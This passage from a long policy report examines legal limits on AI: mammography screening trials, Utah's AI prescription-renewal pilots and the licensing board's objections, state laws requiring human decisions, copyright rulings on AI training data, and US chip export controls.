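| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they include the ones that radiologists missed. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI didn't increase their number. They fell by 12%, but that could be chance. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, while only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards, so some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have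 caught, or that would never have done any harm.

American clinics couldn't get the same saving because they normally use one reader per mammogram. The Swedish AI group needed 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 in the control group, so an American clinic that copied the Swedish method would do about 15% more readings than it does now. It might well find more cancers, but it could save radiologists' time only by leaving some mammograms without a human reader. Federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 forbid this by requiring a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

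### Could AI replace radiologists now?

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, claimed in 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" (quoted in Seth, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*). On this view, the obstacle is regulation, and the main example is screening mammography.

Seth, a radiologist who is also an executive at the AI company Rad AI, replies that finding an abnormality is not the same as judging what it means for a patient with a particular history. He adds that removing the radiologist leaves nobody clearly responsible for mistakes, and that the savings would be small because radiologists' pay is less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. (Rad AI sells software to radiologists, so it would lose customers if hospitals replaced them.)

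The argument about judgement is strong for a complicated scan of a sick patient, but weaker for screening, where most women are healthy and the radiologist mainly decides whom to call back. The argument about responsibility partly supports Katz, since legislators, courts or vendors would have to settle who pays for an error, however good the AI became. But MASAI doesn't prove Katz right, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. A trial in which nobody read the lowest-risk mammograms would test his claim directly.

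Seth is right that the direct savings are small. The United States has fewer than 40,000 radiologists, so at $520,000 each their pay totals at most about $21 billion, or 0.07% of GDP. The gains from removing the rule would have to come mainly from earlier diagnosis and shorter waits.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah has gone further than any other state in letting AI do a doctor's task. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust how a state rule applies to one AI product, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. In January 2026 the office launched a pilot with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford professor Michelle Mello, reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days,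 but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unlawful conduct against Doctronic for prescription renewals. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who is merely the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. So the AI has no licence, and the prescription is still expected to carry a doctor's name. Patients keep their right to sue.

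A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) gives the price as $4, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors costs $39.

The agreement removes human sign-off in stages. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be much looser.)

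### What the 91% and the 97% measure

In May, Utah published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When the AI recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases and usually thought the information unnecessary. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it, which is why some reports give doctors' agreement with the AI as 97% and others as 91%.

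For every 100 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Neither doctor approved on the information available | 2 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor agreed it should have | 19 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought it too cautious | 9 |

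The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had declined to approve, so a second opinion could only raise the score. A second look at the 66 approvals might have found objections too. But doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

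These results suggest that the sign-off is a binding constraint on doctors' time. Doctors review all 100 requests when sign-off is required. If it were dropped, they would review only the 28 that the AI passes on, or 19 if the AI also stopped being too cautious. Fixing the caution while keeping the sign-off would not reduce the number of reviews. The saving in hours is less certain. If a routine approval takes one minute and a difficult case ten, dropping the sign-off would save only about a fifth of the doctors' time.

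Fierce Healthcare found that Utah's Doctronic pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it or the state was moving more slowly than the agreement allowed. Medical Economics reports that the 250-patient threshold applies separately to each class of drug, which could also explain the delay. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence that patients were better off, because most measurements of patient benefit are planned for later stages.

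### The licensing board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April its 11 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused, and in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that the board's role is advisory and invited it to review the data. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

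The board's complaint about the process is fair, but it overstates how carefully doctors review refills. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that clinics often handle renewals in a queue, where a doctor who may not know the patient approves them with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill without asking a doctor. 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so without the AI, some of them may run out of pills.

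In the same memorandum, the office concedes the board's strongest point, that a patient's full medical record matters most in chronic disease and Doctronic's AI may see only which drugs the patient has collected. The office decided against making access to records compulsory, but proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring a doctor's visit at around day 90 for patients on certain blood thinners. It also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Mello worries that easy renewals could lead patients to miss some preventive care, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring them in for check-ups.

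Utah has continued to expand the programme. A second company, Legion Health, may renew some psychiatric drugs, but the Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate between doctors and its AI of more than 98% in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fail that test. In October 2026 Nolla Health received permission for AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, and that doctors will review prescriptions for the next 500 patients daily, after the AI has issued them. The state has about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

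A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which is a matter for the states, and its executives wouldn't tell ABC News whether they had approached the FDA (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That is enough for a pilot, but a company may want a firmer commitment before spending heavily on a national service, since a new FDA commissioner could take a different view.

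### New laws that require a person

Utah removes people from some decisions, but other states are requiring their involvement. Rinehart and Brennen both report that a growing number of state laws address AI in health insurance. California's law, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change the treatment on medical grounds.

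A rule like this takes less of doctors' time than one might expect because it applies only to refusals. If an insurer approves nine in ten requests, AI can approve those immediately and a doctor needs to read only the remaining tenth. Utah's first stage, by contrast, requires a doctor for every case. The insurance rule may even speed up care, since approving a request costs the insurer less than refusing it.

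Laws on AI therapy are stricter. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. Therapists may still use it for paperwork. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar ban, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots that meet rules on disclosure and privacy.

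Some evidence suggests that the Illinois ban blocks a useful service. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *NEJM AI*, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average in the chatbot group, much more than in the waiting-list group. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which an ordinary app might not do. Like the rules against unlicensed legal practice, the ban only restricts organisations, so individuals can still confide in a general chatbot.

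### Drug trials: biology or procedure?

AI may do more for health by finding new drugs than by reading scans, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated in 2021 that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval. The three trial phases took 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years, and the regulator's review, the most visibly legal step, took 1.3 years, about an eighth of the total.

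The phases themselves mix biology with procedure, as in the case of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. Its main trial began enrolling patients in March 2019 and took two years to enroll 1,795. Each patient then needed 18 months of treatment, because the disease progresses too slowly to show a difference much sooner. Analysis and the FDA's review took about another ten months, until full approval in July 2023. Of the 52 months, biology accounts for about a third, recruitment for nearly half, and analysis and review for about a fifth.

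Legal requirements cause only part of the delay in recruitment. The researchers screened almost 6,000 people to find those 1,795, and the pandemic interfered. But ethics approvals, contracts with each hospital and narrow entry criteria also slow recruitment. Britain set a target of cutting the time to set up a commercial trial from about 250 days to 150. Some of the delay may also be organisational, if Dourado is right about the industry's dysfunction.

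Drug companies can shorten some trials by paying to enrol more patients. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 1,000 heart attacks, and 3% of patients have one each year. The trial needs about 33,000 patient-years, which could mean 10,000 patients for 3.3 years or 33,000 patients for one. The larger trial is faster, but it works only if the drug takes effect within a year. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine went from its first volunteers to emergency authorisation in under eight months in 2020, because the companies overlapped the trial phases, enrolled more than 40,000 people and tested the vaccine while infections were soaring. Even then, the FDA wanted a median of two months' safety data after the second dose, which came three weeks after the first.

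The biological wait also depends on what the regulator will accept as proof. The FDA gave lecanemab provisional approval in January 2023, six months before full approval, because an earlier trial had shown that it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Measuring amyloid takes less time than tracking memory decline, but some drugs have removed amyloid without clearly helping patients. Better AI might predict which of these quick measurements reliably show that a drug helps. Until regulators accept such predictions, an AI that designs ten times as many promising Alzheimer's drugs will mostly lengthen the queue of drugs waiting to be tested on the same patients, each of whom still has to take a drug for 18 months.

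## Copyright: court rulings and training experiments on professional material

The rules on court filings and prescriptions limit how people may use a finished AI system. Copyright can take effect earlier, when a developer collects text to train it. If medical publishers stop developers from copying their books, the resulting model may make more medical errors, which would look like a technical limit even though the cause was legal.

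### What professional text adds

The open web has many pages about law and medicine, but much of the best material requires a subscription. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, adds short summaries called headnotes to court opinions. UpToDate, a reference that doctors consult at work, condenses the research on a condition into treatment advice. Textbooks explain a field in a sensible order, and journals publish findings that may take years to reach a public web page.

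Some of this text is valuable mainly because experts have already sorted it. A headnote states one point of law and links to the passage of the opinion that supports it. Someone training a search engine can use the headnote as a query and the linked passage as the correct result.

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so anyone may read a textbook and pass on the correct dose of a drug in their own words. But a developer has to copy the whole text to train a model on it, and therefore needs either permission or a legal defence.

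### Fair use and lost fees

In the United States that defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose and market effect usually matter most. Copying is more likely to be fair if it serves a new purpose, which judges call transformative use, and less likely if it takes customers from the original.

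The market factor can be circular, because every copier who doesn't pay deprives the owner of a possible fee. If all lost fees counted as harm, hardly any copying would be fair. The federal appeals court in New York addressed this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), after scientists at the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the lost fees because a clearing house already sold licences for such copies, and it ruled against Texaco. Under that approach, a lost fee counts if a market for the licence exists or is likely to develop. AI companies that sign licences as a precaution may therefore be making it harder for everyone else to claim fair use.

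### Why Ross lost

Ross Intelligence set out to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to train on Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), and Ross bought training material from another company, LegalEase.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained its legal search engine on about 25,000 memos that LegalEase wrote. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which LegalEase staff labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's engine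 learned from the memos which passages answer which questions, then searched about ten million public-domain opinions, never showing users the headnotes.

The trial judge found that 2,243 of the memo questions were so close to a headnote, and so unlike the underlying opinion, that LegalEase must have copied the headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the first US appeals court to rule on AI training, agreed that this infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright. The judges held that headnotes are original enough to protect because editors choose which points to make and how to word them. They also held that Ross's copying wasn't fair use, since Ross used the headnotes to help build a direct competitor. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

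Ross argued that training an AI was a new purpose. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court called the use "minimally transformative at best" because the training was only a step towards a product that did the same job as Westlaw.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the ruling gets the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for headnotes, because their writers generally follow the court's language and have to describe the law accurately in about 800 characters or fewer. If an opinion's holding fits in one sentence, a second editor would probably write something very similar.

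### How far the ruling reaches

The Third Circuit noted that Ross's AI was "not a generative AI", since it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the court's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in the pending cases. Madigan (2026) takes the same view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders.

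The trial judge had drawn the same line between generative and non-generative AI in 2025, and Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called it murky. The line is odd in one respect, because generative AI may well do more harm to the market. A chatbot writes new text that could replace the text it learned from, whereas Ross's customers saw only public court opinions. A general chatbot's case is helped by its broader purpose, since it writes poems and debugs code as well as answering legal questions, while Ross did one thing, which Westlaw already did. A start-up that trained a generative legal assistant on headnotes would probably lose too, because its product would serve the same purpose as Ross's.

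Five months earlier, the same court had ruled more favorably for a company that copied protected material. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the court found UpCodes' use of copyrighted technical standards transformative and refused to order a preliminary halt to it. UpCodes publishes building codes, and governments had written the standards into law. People have a strong claim to read the law they must obey, but that claim does not extend to headnotes, which are not binding.

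### The two California rulings

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on AI training with copyrighted books, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both found the training highly transformative and ruled it fair use. They disagreed mainly about whether competition from AI-written text counts as harm to the market.

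| | Ross | Anthropic | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Legal search engine | General chatbot | General language model |
| Was the purpose new? | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as harm? | Yes, according to the trial judge | No | No |
| Does a flood of competing AI text count as harm? | Not argued | No | Yes, but the authors gave no real evidence of it |
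| Result | Not fair | Training fair, pirated library not | Fair on this evidence |

Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many books. Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong, because a teacher can't enable one person to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He thought AI could dilute the market for many kinds of writing, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Meta won mainly because the 13 authors who sued it had focused on other arguments.

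Chhabria's theory could be the more dangerous one for AI companies in cases about professional material. Someone who needs to know how to treat a kidney stone mostly wants the correct answer and will take it from a chatbot as readily as from a handbook, whereas a novel's readers may want that particular author. But the harm to the handbook's publisher comes partly from the chatbot supplying facts, which the publisher doesn't own. Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* describes the same difficulty for newspapers, which must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

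The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026. The New York court hearing them is bound by the Texaco ruling, but also by two rulings that allowed the mass scanning of library books for search. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, urges the court to follow the scanning cases. Sag argues that owners can't control the market for a transformative use, and that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't prove a broader market exists. The second argument is reasonable when a company pays a publisher to get past its paywall, but it becomes harder to defend as more companies also pay for text they already have.

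### What Anthropic paid

Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books but not keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million such copies, settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

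Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. That is about $3,110 per book before lawyers' fees. US law sets damages of at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful, so a trial could in theory have cost Anthropic from $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement is about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum.

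Very little of the $3,110 is the price of training. Anthropic also bought print books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup found lawful. At $20 a copy, the same 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. Nearly all of the settlement therefore paid for getting the books the wrong way. (It also covers only past conduct, so it isn't a licence for future models.)

Even so, a leading laboratory could afford the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, which was $1.5 billion. OpenAI spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to The Information. At that rate, the settlement equals about 11% of a year's research and development spending, and the laboratories have grown since.

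An annual bill of that size would still make AI slightly more expensive for its users. In the UK model of Bellon and colleagues, a 9.5% cut in adoption costs adds 0.22 points to TFP by year 5. Licence fees might raise adoption costs by about 3%, since the model is only part of those costs. If the effect is proportional, that would lower TFP by about 0.07 points.

Paying the settlement's price for all training text would be ruinous. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so the settlement comes to roughly $24 per thousand tokens. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, which would cost about $860 billion at that rate. Ordinary web pages would be far cheaper, but they belong to many millions of people, and finding each owner could cost more than the licence. Sag considers licensing at the scale of the internet impossible. This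 is a strong argument against requiring permission for every page, but it is much weaker for textbooks and journals, because a few large publishers own many of them and already have departments that sell rights.

### When copyright is a price and when it is a veto

In the UK model, a licence fee would raise the cost of adopting AI, while a publisher's refusal to license its material would narrow the range of tasks that AI can do. A refusal could be worse for growth, because cheaper computing can offset a fee but doesn't give developers access to the withheld material.

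Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross. It competed with Ross and trained its own AI search on the same headnotes, so keeping a rival out would have been worth more to it than almost any fee Ross could afford. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross closed four years before any court decided whether its copying was fair use. Unlike a large laboratory, a start-up often can't survive years of such uncertainty. Several newer companies in the field evidently saw the danger, since they filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) in support of Ross.

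The veto covered less than it seems, though. Thomson Reuters argued on appeal that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). That would have been slow and expensive at the time, which gave Thomson Reuters something close to a veto over Ross. It is now fairly cheap, without any change in the law, because a language model can read an opinion and write its own summaries. Suppose an opinion averages 4,000 tokens and its summaries 800. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, summarising ten million opinions would cost about $640,000. Lawyers would have to check a sample, and the company would need to make sure the model wasn't repeating Westlaw's wording from memory, but the total cost would still be moderate.

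This works because court opinions are public. Many medical research articles are behind paywalls, and publishers have mostly chosen to sell AI companies access. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, signed agreements in 2025 with the publishers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. The academic publisher Wiley reported $40 million in AI licensing revenue for its 2025 fiscal year, up from $23 million the year before, and the owner of Taylor & Francis expected more than $75 million from such deals in 2024. HarperCollins offered authors a three-year deal with a technology company worth $5,000 per book, half of it for the author.

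Companies may sell their material even to AI firms they compete with. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, has its own AI assistant, yet in 2025 it agreed to supply legal content to Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms. One difference from Ross may be that Harvey's customers also use it to draft contracts and review documents, so it wasn't simply offering a cheaper LexisNexis. A veto seems most likely where one company owns material with no good substitute and the AI tool would do exactly the job the company sells. That describes some valuable databases but not professional knowledge as a whole.

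A wider fair-use defence wouldn't open all of those databases either, because fair use excuses copying without requiring anyone to supply the text. A developer may buy a textbook and scan it, but a subscription to Westlaw or UpToDate comes with a contract that can forbid copying, and the publisher can cut off the account.

### Japan, the European Union and Britain

Japan has one of the most permissive copyright laws. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone copy works for data analysis, even for profit, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy what the works express. The exception doesn't apply if copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The government's standard example of such harm is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A Japanese equivalent of Westlaw might therefore still be able to stop AI developers from copying its database for training.

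The EU's copyright exception for text and data mining lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. This default lets developers use works whose owners can't be found, such as abandoned blogs and forgotten manuals, while a journal publisher can reserve its rights with a few lines of code and then negotiate. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, and held that the exception didn't cover the memorised lyrics.

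Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, and musicians and writers protested. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said it no longer backed that proposal and had no preferred replacement. The uncertainty mainly affects firms that want to train models in Britain. A London law firm can use a model trained in America, and in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025 the High Court held that an image model that stores no copies of its training pictures isn't itself an infringing copy.

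The leading AI models come from the United States, where copyright law on AI training is unsettled and the lawsuits are very large, rather than from Japan, where the law is more permissive. The two countries also differ in chips, talent and investment, so the comparison can't show that copyright has no effect on the pace of AI development. It does suggest that copyright has a smaller effect than those other factors.

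### Training without protected text

The more direct test is to train a model without the protected material and see what gets worse. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected eight terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, computer code and millions of US court opinions. On this text they trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They then compared them with models of the same size trained on ordinary web text with a similar amount of computing power.

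Comma did about as well overall, but its strengths differed from those of Meta's first Llama model. On a broad set of exam questions, including law and medicine, Comma's smaller training run scored about 42%, against 35% for Llama. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to an everyday scene, it scored about 63%, against 76% for Llama. Open text includes a lot of scholarship but little casual writing about daily life, so a model trained without protected text doesn't necessarily lose professional knowledge first.

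But Llama dates from 2023. Alibaba's Qwen3, which Kandpal and colleagues included for reference, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did far better than Comma on most tests. The larger Comma run used two trillion tokens, and had to repeat much of its text to reach that number. So the experiment shows that modest amounts of open text can match protected text, but not that there is enough open text to train a leading model.

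*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) addresses professional material more directly. The researchers trained small models with and without text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Excluding those sites made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but excluding the major publishers made them worse in biomedical research. General facts appear on thousands of pages, so a model can still learn them from the remaining sites, whereas a specialised finding may appear in full in only one journal.

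Publishers must give the National Library of Norway a copy of what they publish, so the library could test how copyrighted text affects language models, which few others can do. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding protected books and newspapers to the training data generally improved the models on Norwegian tasks, but adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The benefit was smaller when the researchers started from a model already trained on a large amount of text rather than from scratch.

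That last result matters most for firms today, since few train a model from scratch. It is also hard to interpret, because nobody outside the company that built the existing model knows how many copyrighted books it had already been trained on. Norwegian also has far less text than English, so each extra book probably helps more in Norwegian.

All these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison at the scale of a leading model. The experiments also measure test scores, not whether a doctor or lawyer could rely on the answers. Still, the three studies agree reasonably well that protected text adds little to general ability but does improve performance in specialised fields, especially when the text is factual.

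### How much text is left

Developers would be short of good text even if copyright didn't exist. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock. The stock is growing, but much more slowly than developers' use of it has been.

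Running out of new text is a less serious limit than it seemed in 2024, because developers can repeat text or train in ways that extract more from each page. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined several such methods and estimated that, with unlimited computing power, they could match ordinary training with about a fifth of the data. Their experiments used only 200 million tokens, so the gain may be different for a leading model.

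Laboratories also pay experts to write new material. Mercor, a company that recruits these experts, said in 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. This comes to about $550 million a year through one supplier, more than a third of the Anthropic settlement. Commissioned writing can replace some protected text fairly cheaply. If a lawyer needed two hours for each of the 25,000 memos that trained Ross, writing them without Westlaw would cost about $4.3 million at Mercor's rate.

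Expert data can also show how to judge a particular answer, which a textbook can't. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 criteria for judging a chatbot's answers in 5,000 medical conversations. For example, the criteria can specify whether a reply about chest pain should have told the patient to call an ambulance. Developers can use criteria like these as a reward in training, which partly makes up for medicine's lack of automatic tests. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answers, so a model can keep improving without training on more books.

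That leaves law and medicine unusually dependent on people, both to write the books and to grade the answers. Copyright affects access to the books but has little effect on the grading. If every publisher withdrew its material, progress in these fields would slow while the laboratories hired more doctors and lawyers. But the laboratories would need most of those doctors and lawyers even if the material were free, because it doesn't show which of a model's own answers are dangerous.

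### Who writes the next edition?

Rights-holders argue that free copying will eventually leave AI short of new material to train on. A publisher pays editors to keep a medical reference up to date because doctors subscribe to it. If those doctors switch to a chatbot trained on the reference, the publisher stops paying the editors, and the next chatbot has to be trained on an out-of-date reference. On this view, copyright supports growth in the long run, even if it slows AI a little now.

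Economic history gives the argument some support. Giorcelli and Moser, in *Copyrights and Creativity* (2020), studied Italian opera in the Napoleonic era, when French conquest brought copyright to some Italian states and not to others. Composers in the states with copyright produced more new operas, but making copyright last long after a composer's death didn't lead to more new operas.

Evidence on the other side comes from the Second World War, when the US government let American publishers reprint German scientific books without the owners' permission, and prices fell. Biasi and Moser (2021) found in *Effects of Copyrights on Science* that other scientists then built on those books more, especially at less wealthy institutions. However, the books already existed, so reprinting them couldn't have discouraged anyone from writing them, and the case therefore resembles training AI on existing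 textbooks much more than training it on future ones.

*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses a theoretical model to study how free use of training data affects creators, consumers and an AI company over time. In the model, free use benefits everybody when training data is plentiful, including creators, who also use the better AI. When data is scarce, free use can hurt creators and consumers, because fewer people produce the new work the AI depends on. If the model is right, the best rule differs by field. Free use of general web text would do little damage because such text is still plentiful, but free use of specialised clinical references could do harm because they are scarce almost by definition.

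How much writing is at risk also depends on who pays for it. Researchers write journal articles for their careers and seldom receive royalties, so lost sales would hurt journals first and research only indirectly. People who write and edit textbooks, handbooks and headnotes depend much more directly on sales.

Readers may leave even where no one has infringed copyright. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to it. Those programmers had never been paid, so a licence fee wouldn't have kept them. Headnotes could lose readers too. If a model can summarise ten million public court opinions for less than a million dollars, some lawyers will cancel Westlaw even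 if developers stop copying headnotes. Copyright gives Thomson Reuters no claim against a summary that a model wrote from the opinion.

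## Export controls: chips, model access and the gap between countries

Export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad, can leave a whole country short of the chips used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the US government decides who may buy them. If an AI service in Shanghai is slow or limits how much people can use it, the cause may be that the US government refused an export licence for chips.

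### From a refused licence to a shortage

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, sets a performance threshold for chips, and anyone selling a chip above it to a restricted country needs a licence. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the rules also cover foreign products made with American technology. A Chinese developer can still buy weaker chips, buy Chinese ones, smuggle the restricted ones or rent computing power in another country. These options all tend to make computing more expensive or harder to get, so the developer runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users.

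How long export controls delay a country depends on how fast its computing power is growing. Suppose controls leave a country with a fifth of the computing power it would otherwise have. If its computing power grows fivefold a year, it reaches any given level one year late. If it doubles every year, the delay is 2.3 years, and at 20% a year, the delay is almost nine years. In the meantime, the country can do only a fifth as much AI work.

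### The American rules from 2022 to 2026

| Date | What the US government did |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Changed the thresholds and added more countries |
| January 2025 | Issued a worldwide licensing framework, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
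| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of the much stronger H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad, and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

After the 2022 limits, Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just below them. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS changed the parameters in 2023 to close such loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which the government banned and then allowed again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

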